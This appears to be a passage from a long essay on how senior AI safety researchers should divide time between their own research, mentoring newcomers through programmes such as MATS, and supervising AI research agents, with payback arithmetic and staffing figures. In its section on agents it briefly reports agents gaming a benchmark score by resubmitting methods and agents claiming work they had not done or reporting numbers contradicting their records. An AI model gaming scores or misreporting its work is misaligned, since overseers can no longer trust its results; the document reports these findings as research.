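No named senior alignment researcher seems to have published reasons for refusing mentees or taking fewer. That may only be because people who run programmes write about mentoring, while people who decline it spend their time on research. One indirect sign comes from Kidd, who said that the complaint about MATS dropping mentors who worked on the real problems concerned two people, one of whom had seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a research scholar.

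Shlegeris told Bergal that Redwood and MATS had different philosophies of how to get more technical safety research done, and that it was very unclear which was better. He thought MATS looked "at the very least competitive", and that any rule of thumb that counted against working on MATS in its early days had turned out to be badly wrong. He heads a research organisation, so he might have been expected to prefer direct research.

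### Whether growth lowers the field's standards

Mentoring can also affect researchers unconnected to the mentee. Kidd mentions an influential 2022 memo that argued against building a mass movement in AI safety, because rapid growth would dilute the quality of the field. He says he doesn't really understand the concern, because programmes and funders can keep their standards high, forums can moderate posts, and funders can slow growth if it goes wrong. He expects that the field as a whole would achieve more even if the average researcher became worse.

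His last point is correct as arithmetic. If 50 researchers who each produce half a unit of work join 100 who each produce one unit, the average falls from 1 to 0.83, but the total rises from 100 to 125. The newcomers reduce the total only if they make the others less productive, and in this example the original 100 would have to lose more than a quarter of their output.

His main critic thinks this can happen. In the critic's account, people who are drawn to the field and then rejected feel they deserved its money and places. They learn to present themselves as what evaluators want, which makes it harder for everyone to tell good work from bad. The critic compares this with the pressure on elite universities to lower admission standards and inflate grades. Kidd said he hadn't felt much pressure from rejected applicants, and that MATS had raised its bar with every programme for four years.

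The critic also claimed that by the end of a MATS programme, half the participants couldn't explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd thought this was wrong, but agreed that fellows now spend more time on experiments and less on strategy, which he considers a good thing. Someone who had attended both MATS 4.0 and MATS 8.0 said a few people in the later cohort seemed never to have thought about the risk, but most were very concerned. This person guessed that quality had dropped slightly, and said the earlier cohort had more very impressive people and more very incompetent ones.

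That is one person's impression, but it suggests a loss that average ratings would miss. If a few exceptional people do most of the good, a selection process that rejects the weakest applicants along with some of the strangest and best can raise the average while lowering the total. Another commenter suggested a simpler cause, that the first cohorts drew on people who had cared about the problem for years, and most of them have already been through the programme.

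In its 2023 reply, MATS addressed a related worry that newcomers will adopt their mentors' opinions. MATS told scholars to "download but don't defer" to their mentors' views, had them write a plan a month into the programme explaining which risk their project addressed, and housed scholars from different research streams together. Several scholars had changed mentors when their interests diverged. MATS also conceded that fast growth is a risk, and that slower and more careful research would be wiser if the field had more time.

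## How short timelines and AI research agents change the comparison

The importance of MATS's concession about slower growth depends on how much time the field has. In the break-even case, the mentee did useful work for 3.6 years, and about two thirds of the research came after the second year. If AI systems take over alignment research within the first two years, the mentor will have given up her own hours for research that mostly never happens. She could also spend her free day supervising AI research agents, which carry out tasks over hours or days with some human direction.

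### How long a mentor waits for her return

Mentoring takes time now and produces research later. The mentor makes up for that time once the research she caused equals the research she gave up. In the break-even case, she gave up 0.05 of an average researcher's yearly output and caused a tenth of the mentee's research, so the mentee has to produce half of an average researcher's yearly output to make up for it. A beginner who produces 0.30 of an average researcher's output takes 0.5 / 0.30 ≈ 1.7 years in the field to do that.

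The table gives the payback time in years for three kinds of mentee. As before, the beginners produce 0.30 of an average year's output in each of their first two years and 0.70 a year after that. The nearly independent mentee produces 0.70 a year from the start.

| Mentee | Mentor's research hour worth 1 average hour | Worth 2 | Worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner, mentor caused 10% | 1.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 |
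| Beginner, mentor caused 25% | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Nearly independent, mentor caused 10% | 0.7 | 1.4 | 3.6 |

The wait for a mentee's work to make up for the mentor's lost research time is counted from when the mentee takes a job, so the full wait also includes about three months for the programme and the length of the job search. The best researchers wait longest because the hours they gave up were the most valuable.

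The table includes only the late return, which is the mentee's career. The early return is the research the mentee does during the programme and just after it. By the earlier estimate, an additional paper takes about 310 mentor hours, of which the mentor would have spent perhaps 155 on her own research. If she would need more than 155 hours to write a comparable paper herself, the early return alone makes up for the research time she loses, whatever the mentee's later career.

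The publication records of recent MATS fellows suggest that even the early return from mentoring can take a year or more to appear in print. A mentor and her colleagues can use a result before it is published, so a mentor who needs results soon should choose projects whose results she would use herself.

### What a later year of research is worth

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 model discounts research by 20% a year, so research that begins in t years is worth 0.8^t as much as research today. An undergraduate with two years left needs roughly eight years to finish a PhD. By then the factor is 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17, so one research year now is worth about six then. If research instead became 20% more valuable with each year of delay, the factor would be 1.2⁸ ≈ 4.3, and one research year now would be worth only about 0.23 of a year then.

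The modellers discount later research because new areas of machine learning often grow exponentially at first. Good work does more for a topic when three people study it than when 300 do, and early researchers can influence the direction of everyone who follows. They thought interpretability could plausibly have 20% more researchers today if it had started a year earlier. They found even a 30% discount rate plausible and noted that shorter timelines would raise it.

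People who think later safety research is worth more than earlier research, and so prefer a negative discount rate, argue that the most useful work needs more advanced models and better concepts than researchers have yet. The modellers replied that language models already show forms of deception and power-seeking, and that work on benchmarks should carry over to later systems. They conceded that their discount rate did not reflect a consensus. Their growth argument is strongest for topics that almost nobody studies, so a mentor whose mentee will join a crowded area should probably use a lower rate.

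In the break-even case, a 20% discount reduces the mentee's 1.72 research years to about 1.09. Mentoring is then the better use of time if an hour of the mentor's research is worth less than 2.2 average hours, down from 3.4. If later research is instead worth more, at the same 20% rate, the 1.72 years become 2.6 and the threshold rises to 5.2.

The discount matters far more over a whole career. If the mentee stays for 40 years, the threshold is about 54 average hours without discounting. At 20% a year it is about 5, because research in the 2040s and later counts for almost nothing. A mentor who accepts the modellers' 20% rate can therefore ignore most of the mentee's career.

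### If useful human research ends soon

Someone who expects AI systems to replace human researchers around a particular date should count human research only up to that date, rather than apply a discount rate, which reduces the weight of later research gradually.

Suppose that useful human research ends 1.5 years after the mentee starts work. The mentee produces 1.5 × 0.30 = 0.45 quality-adjusted years, and the mentor's tenth of that is 0.045, slightly less than the 0.05 she spent. For a researcher of average productivity, the loss is about five hours of research. If her hours are worth five times the average, she gives up 0.25 quality-adjusted years to gain 0.045.

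Small changes can restore the balance for the average researcher:

- A nearly independent mentee produces 1.5 × 0.70 = 1.05 years, and a tenth of that is 0.105. Such a mentee would probably have done well anyway, but even if the mentor caused only 5%, she gains 0.053 and just breaks even.
- If she takes a beginner for whom she makes more difference, and causes a quarter of the research, she gains 0.11.
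- If she spends 50 hours on the mentee instead of 100, her cost falls to 0.025.
- If the mentee builds a tool that saves her 20 hours, her cost falls to 0.03.

None of these is enough on its own for a researcher whose hours are worth five times the average. She would need several of them together, or would have to count on an exceptional mentee.

Nobody knows the date, though, and a researcher can be fairly confident that time is short and still be right to mentor. If the only possibilities are 1.5 years and the original 3.6, an average researcher should mentor unless she is more than 96% sure that it is 1.5. The threshold falls to 57% if her hours are worth twice the average, and to 17% if they are worth three times the average. Her beliefs about timelines matter most if she is moderately better than average. The weakest researchers should mentor in nearly every case, and the strongest should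 not mentor on either timeline.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI described strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A fellow who starts at MATS in January 2027 will finish around the end of March, a year before that. If human research stopped mattering on the target date, a beginner would have time to produce only 0.30 of a research year, and the mentor's tenth of that would be 0.03.

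But a company's target is weak evidence of when it will succeed, and even if it does, people could still have useful work to do. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* (2026) reports that in June, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Jakub Pachocki, who runs its research, expected that AI systems might do "a significant fraction" of the company's research by March 2028, working alongside its researchers. They thought that deciding what is worth doing would remain a key role for people in the long term.

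In the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, someone who expects AI to surpass top human experts in 2028 guessed that perhaps half of the people who start in AI safety over the next year will always be worse at research than the best AI systems. This commenter would already put less effort into recruiting complete beginners. One reply was that newcomers, even some university students, often do useful work within a year, so most training still looks good on very short timelines. Another reply was that very little of what people in AI safety achieve comes from their research.

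The last reply may be a good defence of courses and conferences, but it doesn't apply to a senior researcher who would be teaching research. The first commenter answered that someone who can't contribute to research will struggle to find mentors, because mentors won't benefit from working with them. A mentor should therefore ask how soon each applicant will be able to do something that an agent can't, which for some may be never.

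### Agents as another use of a supervisor's hour

An AI agent returns its work within hours or days, so its supervisor recovers the time spent on it almost immediately. Agents also keep improving without any effort from the supervisor, as developers release better models.

In its September post, OpenAI claimed to have reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company relied on its own measurements, and agents still needed a person to step in on more than half of the tasks that would take someone four to eight hours, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*.

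In a November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For four- to eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved, so the increases may not be due only to better models.

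OpenAI's agents now work 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, up from 0.5, according to a Russian news article on the November report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is 5.7 agent hours for each hour the researcher works. In the earlier worked example, a mentor spent 100 hours on two mentees who each worked about 400 hours, or eight mentee hours for each hour of hers. The researchers spent only part of their day directing agents, so their ratio of agent hours to hours spent directing is higher than 5.7, perhaps above the mentor's. However, an agent hour isn't the same as a mentee hour, and nobody has published a good way to convert between them.

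Using agents at that scale is expensive. The median OpenAI researcher's agent use in October came to $2,400 a day at list prices, or $48,000 over 20 working days. That is more than twice a MATS fellow's monthly stipend and maximum computing budget combined. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price for its own models, but a researcher at a small non-profit pays list price for agents, while mentoring programmes pay for her mentees.

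Some researchers at OpenAI already prefer the agents. In July, The Information reported that Noam Brown, a senior researcher at the company, would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks, and that OpenAI would probably offer few human internships. In the November survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. OpenAI sells these agents, and a team that has rebuilt its work around a tool will give up a lot to avoid losing it suddenly, but the answers are still a sign of what managers might do with their next vacancy.

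### What agents do well and badly

Most of OpenAI's figures concern general AI research. The closest test in alignment is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). It covered ten failures with public benchmarks, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, agents first surveyed the literature. Then five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results on a forum. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and received a score. The score was how much of the gap the method closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The evaluators rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at general tasks.

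For all ten failures, the agents' best methods beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. They also worked on larger models. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' methods beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

The human researchers submitted one attempt and never saw a score, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. For this reason, Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison, and they add that their participants may not represent the strongest alignment researchers. At the $4 an hour per agent they report in model fees, five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960, while one human idea cost up to $1,200 at $150 an hour. The $960 excludes computing and the time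 people spent building the system and checking its benchmarks.

The second experiment bears more directly on mentoring. In 30 runs the agents started from a human researcher's idea, and in another 30 they chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well, so research direction from an experienced person seems to have added nothing on this sort of problem. But people had already chosen the failures, the benchmarks and the rules, and choosing what to measure is a large part of a senior researcher's job. All the agents had also read the same human literature.

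Agents also need checking. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research, where success is hard to measure, and that an agent that optimized harder for its score could manipulate the evaluation.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and paid computing. The researchers who wrote each submission then graded the agents' work as conference reviewers and rejected it in both cases, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

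The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors'. But their later judgement was poor. They discarded their best ideas after small tests on artificial data, and one planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When automated reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims but never started again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

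A mentor supplies this kind of research taste in a weekly meeting. Kirgis and colleagues gave the agents no such guidance, so they can't say how much an hour of it each day would have helped. They had only two papers and five runs, the reviewers knew that AI had written the drafts, and some of the team were publicly sceptical of rapid AI self-improvement. One of the five runs used GPT-5.6 Sol in a different setup, and it failed in much the same ways.

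A newer test, *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), found similar weaknesses. Scientists in physics, chemistry and related fields, nearly all from American national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to their own papers and set the conditions each follow-up had to meet. Nine agents each attempted 15 follow-ups, and none of the 135 papers met every condition, though that is a strict standard. An automated judge found that 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had not done or reported numbers that contradicted its own records. The agents had an expert's research direction and explicit standards from the start, so a good brief was not enough. GPT-6 Astra, the newest OpenAI model in the test, passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, while most of the agents never passed it.

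That gap is a reason not to rely on any one of these tests for long. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a test run once shows only what the models of that time could do, and tests repeated on later models show large gains. A mentee who starts now will compete with the agents of 2027 and 2028, and the failures of judgement seen in 2026 may disappear in less time than a MATS extension takes.

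### Two conclusions about junior researchers

Mentoring may lose value because AI agents will do junior researchers' work. Employers told MATS in late 2025 that they expected less demand for junior technical staff within two to five years. Most of the technical organisations MATS interviewed expected people who create new research directions to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over daily experiments. A programme that mainly trains people to run experiments for an existing agenda may therefore be preparing them for jobs that are about to disappear.

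The other conclusion is that mentoring gains value, because human judgement will limit what anyone can do with agents. In the same interviews, employers said senior engineers used AI tools far more effectively than junior ones. Seniors corrected badly designed code that juniors often accepted and built into software that someone later had to rewrite. In November, OpenAI's researchers believed they were still better than the agents at choosing promising directions and at judging code, data and scientific writing. Those working on safety credited people with all the main ideas behind the company's recent models, but one colleague who trains models was not at all sure that people's advantage over agents would last.

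Both conclusions can be true of the same mentee at different times. At first she produces less than an agent would and takes more of her mentor's time. If she develops good judgement while agents still need directing, she can direct a dozen of them, and her research is then worth many times the 0.30 of a year assumed above. If she develops it later, the mentor gets nothing back.

### The additive and multiplicative models

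*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a LessWrong post, gives two simple models of how human and AI work combine. In the additive model, people do some of the research needed to solve alignment and AI does the rest, so output is H + A. In the multiplicative model, people manage AI systems that do the research, and output is H × A, where H is how well people can direct and judge the work.

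Suppose H is 10 and A is 90. Adding one unit to H raises output by 1% in the additive model (from 100 to 101) and by 10% in the multiplicative model (from 900 to 990). If A then grows tenfold, the same unit adds about 0.1% in the additive model and still 10% in the multiplicative one. As A grows, a mentor who believes the additive model should expect her mentees to matter less every year, while one who believes the multiplicative model has reason to start training them now.

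The multiplicative model doesn't by itself favour mentoring over direct research, because either can raise H. If the limit is how many hours competent people can spend checking agents, two supervisors can check twice as much as one, and mentoring is a good way to gain a second supervisor. If the limit is how deeply the best person understands the problem, the senior researcher should deepen her own understanding, which probably means doing research. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes the limit both as people's capacity to oversee AI's output and as their understanding of the subject.

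One commenter on the post disputes that either limit will last. They expect a shortage of human supervisors to matter less soon than the danger of deploying powerful AI at all, and would rather work on methods for overseeing AI systems safely. Such methods would help everyone's research, much like the new method compared with mentoring in the break-even case. Another commenter found language models useful only on subjects they almost knew already, because they could then recognise a wrong answer. That fits the employers' accounts of junior engineers, and it suggests that someone with too little knowledge may do worse with agents than without them.

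Which model fits the experiments depends on the kind of research. Where a benchmark can measure success, as in Chen and colleagues' work, human direction added nothing after people had set up the problem, which is closer to the additive model. Where it can't, as in the papers that Kirgis and colleagues studied, agents with plenty of resources made no progress because they lacked judgement, as the multiplicative model predicts. So a mentor has more reason to use agents instead of mentees for tuning training methods against benchmarks than for work on open questions. But judgement about open questions also takes longest to teach, so the mentees whom agents are least likely to replace have the longest payback times.

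The senior researcher's unfinished work may also remain useful after the cut-off. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even a very incomplete research agenda can guide future AI researchers, so that people don't have to rely entirely on the AI's judgement about what to pursue. This applies most to theoretical work that would otherwise take people decades. A critic in the comments agreed that partial work was better than nothing, but thought short timelines still reduced its usefulness perhaps tenfold and suspected theorists of looking for reasons to continue. If the argument is right, it strengthens the case for direct research by the few people who can set such an agenda, but it supports mentoring only if the mentee can extend the agenda before the AI does.

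Another commenter there expected a period when agents are very good at carrying out research but bad at managing it, and leading companies are eager to hire human experts to supervise large numbers of them. People without recognisable credentials or good relations with the companies would be less likely to get those jobs. A mentor can provide both, through a joint paper and a reference, even if the mentee's first results become obsolete within months. The same commenter advised postponing engineering-heavy projects until engineering becomes cheap, which would rule out many of the projects mentors now give newcomers.

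Mentees can also direct agents themselves, so the choice between mentees and agents is less stark. Chen, the first author of the study in which agents beat the human proposals, was in Anthropic's fellowship programme when the study appeared. Agents answer many of the questions that used to go to colleagues, and one OpenAI team has closed its staffed support sessions, so a mentor may need fewer hours per mentee than the 2024 figures imply. She will learn more about a mentee's judgement by asking in their weekly meeting which of the agents' results the mentee rejected, and why, than by reading code.

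## How programmes, laboratories and mentors divide senior time

Each extra mentee usually adds less than the one before and takes a more valuable hour from the researcher with the free day. She should therefore add mentoring until the next hour of it is worth no more than an hour of direct research, whether she supervises mentees, agents or mentees who direct agents.

In this form the rule assumes that every hour of mentoring comes out of research. When some of it comes out of email or rest, she should keep adding mentees as long as

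value of the next mentoring hour > displacement rate × value of a research hour.

Suppose a mentor spends 200 hours on her fourth mentee for each resulting paper, and could write a comparable paper herself in 150. If all 200 hours displace research, she should stop at three mentees. If only half do, she loses 100 research hours per paper, and the fourth mentee is worth taking. But a fourth mentee may also break up her mornings, which would displace more research. If 80% of the hours displace research, she loses 160 research hours per paper and should stop at three.

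A mentee needs tens of hours over several months, so a mentor can't really add mentoring an hour at a time. She applies the rule to the total hours a mentee will need when deciding whether to accept them, and to single hours only later, when a mentee asks for a longer meeting or another round of comments.

### When the best mentor should do research

The rule gives a surprising result when two people could mentor. Suppose A and B each have 100 hours. A would produce 10 units by doing research or 12 by mentoring, and B would produce 4 by doing research or 8 by mentoring.

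| Who mentors | A's output | B's output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| A only | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| B only | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Both | 12 | 8 | 20 |

A is the better mentor, but if only one of them can mentor, it should be B. Mentoring would raise B's output by 4 units and A's by only 2. A would be the right choice only if A produced more than 14 units by mentoring. B is worse at both jobs but gives up less by mentoring, which economists call a comparative advantage.

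If there are enough mentees, both should mentor, because each produces more that way. The example therefore matters most where something else, such as a programme's budget for fellows, limits the number of mentors. If such a programme picks the mentor with the better record, it will pick A and lose two units.

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that a few senior people on Google DeepMind's safety team deal with the rest of the company, and that much of the other researchers' impact comes from producing evidence that supports those senior people. He thinks his manager, Rohin Shah, has made the company safer by becoming a technical adviser whom decision makers trust, which takes a lot of time away from research. Time Shah spends mentoring may therefore displace advice to the company's leaders, which may be worth more than research or mentoring. Nanda suggests that outsiders write instead to someone who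 joined his team in the past year, because that person is more likely to have time, knows enough to be useful, and can pass promising ideas to senior colleagues.

### What mentors promise

MATS now promises fellows at least one hour of mentor time a week, which is close to what mentors could spare in 2023. Rocket, Gil and colleagues reviewed the summer 2023 cohort for MATS and wrote that mentors often had only one to two hours a week to discuss the technical side of a project.

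Meeting each fellow for an hour takes a mentor much more time than meeting all of them together for an hour. The table shows what some recent streams advertise, and how many hours of meetings a week each arrangement would take a mentor with four fellows. Four is only for comparison, and some of these mentors probably have fewer.

| Stream | Advertised meetings | Weekly hours with four fellows |
|---|---|---|
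| Alignment Research Center | At least one hour with each fellow, often two to three | 4 to 12 |
| Theory of trust in AI | One hour with each fellow, plus two hours as a group | 6 |
| AI control | One hour with each fellow | 4 |
| Neel Nanda | An hour and a half with each pair | 3 |
| Arthur Conmy | One hour as a group | 1 |

Mentors also spend a good deal of time outside the regular meetings. Conmy often arranges extra meetings to check how fellows are doing, and helps with obstacles between meetings. The control stream's mentor likes daily updates on Slack. If he spends five minutes on each update, four fellows add about an hour and forty minutes to his week.

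Mentors also differ in ways that averages don't show. Rocket and colleagues found that the summer 2023 mentors fell into two groups, one of which spent much more time with fellows than the other. About half of the fellows said their mentor discussed only the broad outline of the project, while the rest had a mentor who went into the details. Mentors who spent more time with fellows weren't particularly likely to go into detail.

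The load on each MATS mentor has probably fallen, though the promise to fellows hasn't changed much. MATS had 15 mentors for 60 fellows in summer 2023, or four fellows each, and announced 100 mentors for 120 fellows for summer 2026. At two hours per fellow, the average mentor's contact time would drop from eight hours a week to 2.4. The comparison is rough because some of the 100 mentors share projects, but the drop fits the marginal rule. If a first mentee is usually worth more than a fourth, a programme with plenty of willing mentors should give each of them only a few. The drop may also mean that a larger share of the mentors are junior.

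### What laboratories disclose

Laboratories tend to say who will mentor and what the mentoring should produce, but not how many hours it will take. Anthropic launched its fellowship as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, matched each with staff mentors for six months, and aimed for every fellow to finish with a first-author or joint first-author paper. If the mentors gave each fellow three hours a week, more than most MATS mentors promise, 15 fellows would have taken 1,170 hours over 26 weeks, a little over half of one person's working year. Choosing the fellows would add to this, but a company with dozens of researchers can probably spare the time if it doesn't all come from two or three people.

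Fellowships may take up senior researchers' time, since fellows want to work with famous researchers. In its call for the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic listed Jan Leike, one of the best-known people in alignment, among the possible mentors. The listing doesn't show how many fellows he takes or how often he meets them. The programme has also expanded beyond alignment and now has five workstreams, including machine learning systems and reinforcement learning, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. Some staff time therefore goes to fellows who aren't working on safety.

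In April, OpenAI (2026) announced its own pilot safety fellowship, which runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows get a stipend, computing resources and mentorship from the company's researchers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). The article says the announcement came hours after *The New Yorker* reported that OpenAI had dissolved two teams concerned with the risks of advanced AI. If the teams were dissolved, the company may have fewer senior safety researchers left to mentor the fellows. The fellowship may also have been partly meant to improve the company's reputation, though the timing alone is weak evidence for that.

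The best figures for Google DeepMind and Redwood Research come from staff who mentor through MATS. Redwood's researchers share a mentoring stream with Anthropic and OpenAI, in which fellows meet their project's mentor and collaborators weekly. One primary mentor makes the main decisions on each project, and co-mentors attend when they can. Some teams also hold daily meetings without a mentor.

Nanda has given the most detail about his own week. He told 80,000 Hours that he takes eight new mentees about every six months and can supervise that many in "one evening a week". Four pairs at an hour and a half each come to six hours, which is a long evening. But he isn't good at getting people to move on, so he had about 16 mentees at the time, which he called "kind of an issue". Meetings with 16 would take 12 hours a week, too long for one evening, so the additional eight probably cut into his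 working days, though the first eight may displace little research. If he mentors in the evening, some of that time is his own rather than Google DeepMind's, so his hours are a poor guide to how much time the company gives.

University groups work on similar terms. For the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort, mentors from New York University's alignment group offered one hour a week for each project, with a small team of fellows on each. For a team of three, that is 20 minutes per fellow. The mentors also offered occasional individual meetings, a meeting for the whole stream, detailed comments on drafts and replies on Slack within about two days.

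### How MATS allots places

Kidd told Into AI Safety that 275 people had applied to mentor at MATS in the summer and that it had to reject about 80% of them. Thirty expert advisers reviewed the applications. MATS accepted roughly the top 10%, rejected the bottom 40% and made its own choices among the rest. It judged returning mentors by ratings from former fellows and MATS staff, and new mentors by merit and by whether they would bring a research area that MATS wanted to support. Rejecting 80% would leave about 55 people, but 100 mentors were announced for summer 2026, so MATS may count several mentors within one stream separately.

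In this account, Kidd doesn't mention what applicants would otherwise do with their time, which is the difference between A and B. MATS did consider this when it chose mentors for winter 2023–24, and it also asked whether a mentor already had a good supply of students or recruits, in which case MATS would add little. But the number of fellows it could pay for depended partly on funders' enthusiasm for the mentors, which gave it a reason to prefer A, whose name would raise more money.

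MATS divided that winter's places by the value of one more fellow to each mentor, up to a maximum that the mentor had stated, which is close to the marginal rule. Suppose that it has six places and makes these estimates:

| Mentor | First fellow | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, well-known agenda | 10 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Experienced, narrower agenda | 8 | 4 | 2 | – | – |
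| New | 5 | 4 | – | – | – |

MATS would assign the six places by taking the six highest numbers in the table: 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5. The first mentor would get four fellows and the other two would get one each, for a total of 45, compared with 40 if each mentor got two. The new mentor would get a fellow before the first mentor got a fifth, even though the first mentor is better at supervising.

Some mentors got the maximum number of fellows they had said they would take, and two took more, but funding limited how many the rest could take. MATS cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour after alumni said that many of them would have come for less, which let it admit about 18 more people. At the cohort's mean of 30 contact hours per fellow, they used up to 540 hours of mentors' time. MATS also preferred to fund another fellow immediately rather than save the money for a later cohort, because the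 applicants it was rejecting were already quite talented.

Under this method, MATS estimates what a fellow would gain, but relies almost entirely on the mentor to account for her own lost research when she sets her maximum number of fellows. This works well if she weighs the value of another mentee against the value of the research she would give up. If she sets the maximum by how many co-authored papers she wants, MATS may give her more fellows than is good for the field.

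### Saving mentor hours

A mentor who can supervise a fellow in fewer hours can take more fellows or do more research. Research managers are the only method of saving mentors' time for which MATS has published a figure for the hours saved. MATS first tried them in autumn 2023 with Ethan Perez, a mentor from Anthropic. A staff member met each of his fellows weekly, asked about progress, obstacles, computing needs and feedback for Perez, and sent him a report. Perez wrote that the notes gave him "almost all of the value" of his individual check-ins and wished MATS had started sooner.

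When MATS extended this to most of the winter cohort, the median mentor gained four hours, or about 24 minutes a week, which was 4 to 5% of the average mentor's contact hours. Fellows gained about 1,200 hours in total, compared with 130 for mentors.

Research managers save mentors little time, partly because they do work that many mentors would have skipped. In a survey, 57% of mentors said they probably would not have spent the extra time with their fellows themselves. A research manager can even add to a mentor's hours. One mentor replaced group meetings with individual ones, which took longer but may well have been better, after a research manager passed on what the fellows wanted. According to *Applying to MATS*, research managers now also help with conference submissions and publication, work that supervisors usually do. They may therefore save mentors more time than they did in 2024.

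MATS does not report how many mentor hours its coding tests saved. In winter 2023–24 it paid an outside company to test general programming ability, but it had too few tests, so mentors still had to read every application. One mentor also spent time choosing applicants for coding interviews that never took place. Later screening probably saved more time, since MATS removed 64% of applicants for summer 2026 before any mentor saw them. A cut of that size would have saved the most selective mentor of winter 2023–24 about six of the nine and a half hours spent reading applications per mentee.

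Screening can also remove the wrong people. Of the fellows accepted in winter 2023–24, 40% had a perfect score on the coding test, compared with 15% of applicants, so mentors valued programming. Yet one mentor rejected two applicants, one with a perfect score and one with a nearly perfect score, then said in a later survey that they wished applicants had more programming experience. Since scores barely predict mentors' later ratings, a test is most useful for removing people who can't program at all and is a weak basis for ranking the rest.

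With staged admissions, a mentor does most of the work after learning more about each trainee. In winter 2023–24 Nanda accepted 30 people into a remote trial and took ten of them into the main programme. He spent the first three weeks lecturing, brainstorming open problems and doing research live in front of the group. The trainees then did research sprints in pairs, which largely decided who continued. Successful pairs kept their sprint projects, so he didn't have to find them new ones.

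Lecturing to 30 people takes about as long as lecturing to ten, so trainees spend most of the extra time a trial requires. MATS thinks the trial was worth it even for those who didn't get through, and 14 people chose to attend without any chance of a place. A trial saves the mentor time if it prevents enough bad matches. Suppose it takes 20 hours of her time per cohort and an unsuitable mentee would waste 40. Preventing one bad match every two cohorts would then save her as much time as the trial takes. A mentor who takes one or two mentees a year would probably do better to let a programme run the trial.

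Finally, newer researchers can mentor beginners. Nanda thinks junior people often mentor newcomers well and are much more likely to have time. He advises people to write to a paper's first author instead of the prominent academic at the end of the author list. Kidd says many MATS fellows have gone on to mentor for AI Safety Camp or SPAR during their extension or soon afterwards. He also gives other programmes the names of 100 to 150 mentor applicants who were good enough for MATS but didn't get a place.

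The example of A and B supports this division, but only if B is a reasonably good mentor. New mentors are more likely to lack experience and famous ones to lack time, though a beginner may not need a very experienced mentor to get started.

### What mentors and employers gain

Mentors don't receive the whole value of their mentoring, so even a mentor who understands the rule may not follow it. Suppose an hour of mentoring leads to 1.2 hours' worth of research that wouldn't otherwise happen, and takes half an hour from the mentor's own research. The field gains 0.7 hours. But if the people who judge her career credit her with a quarter of the mentee's work, she gains 0.3 hours of credit and loses 0.5, so she has a reason to refuse. Her employer also loses if it keeps only a third of the benefit because the mentee goes to work elsewhere.

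Authorship credit can lead a senior researcher to mentor too little or too much. Anthropic wants its fellows to be first authors, and projects in the stream it shares with Redwood and OpenAI usually lead to a first-author or joint first-author paper for the fellow. The mentor is listed elsewhere, so an employer who counts only first-author papers when hiring or promoting gives her no credit for this work. An employer who counts all papers equally makes mentoring look better than it is. If a mentee's paper is worth a third as much as one of her own but counts the same, an hour of mentoring that adds only 0.4 times as much to the field's research as an hour of her own work adds 1.2 times as much to her record, and she will keep taking mentees after she should have stopped.

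Hiring is a more direct reward for mentoring. Nanda persuaded Josh Engels, a doctoral student he had mentored through MATS, to leave his degree a few years early and join Nanda's team at Google DeepMind. A company that recruits this way gets back some of the time its staff spent mentoring, while the university loses a student it helped train. Companies therefore have more reason to mentor people they might hire than people who want to work in government or start their own organisation, even if the field needs the latter more.

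Within a team, the mentor's interests are closer to the mentee's. Nanda says his life is much easier if the people on his team are great researchers, so he has good reason to teach them. Some supervisors have the opposite incentive. He has heard of professors who delay their students' graduation for as long as possible to keep their labour, and he says some industry teams just want an engineer. A student kept on in this way takes up supervision that might benefit a newcomer more.

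A mentor who enjoys the work as much as Nanda does may accept mentees for very little credit. That is good for the field as long as the mentees gain enough, but she may also keep accepting them when they don't.

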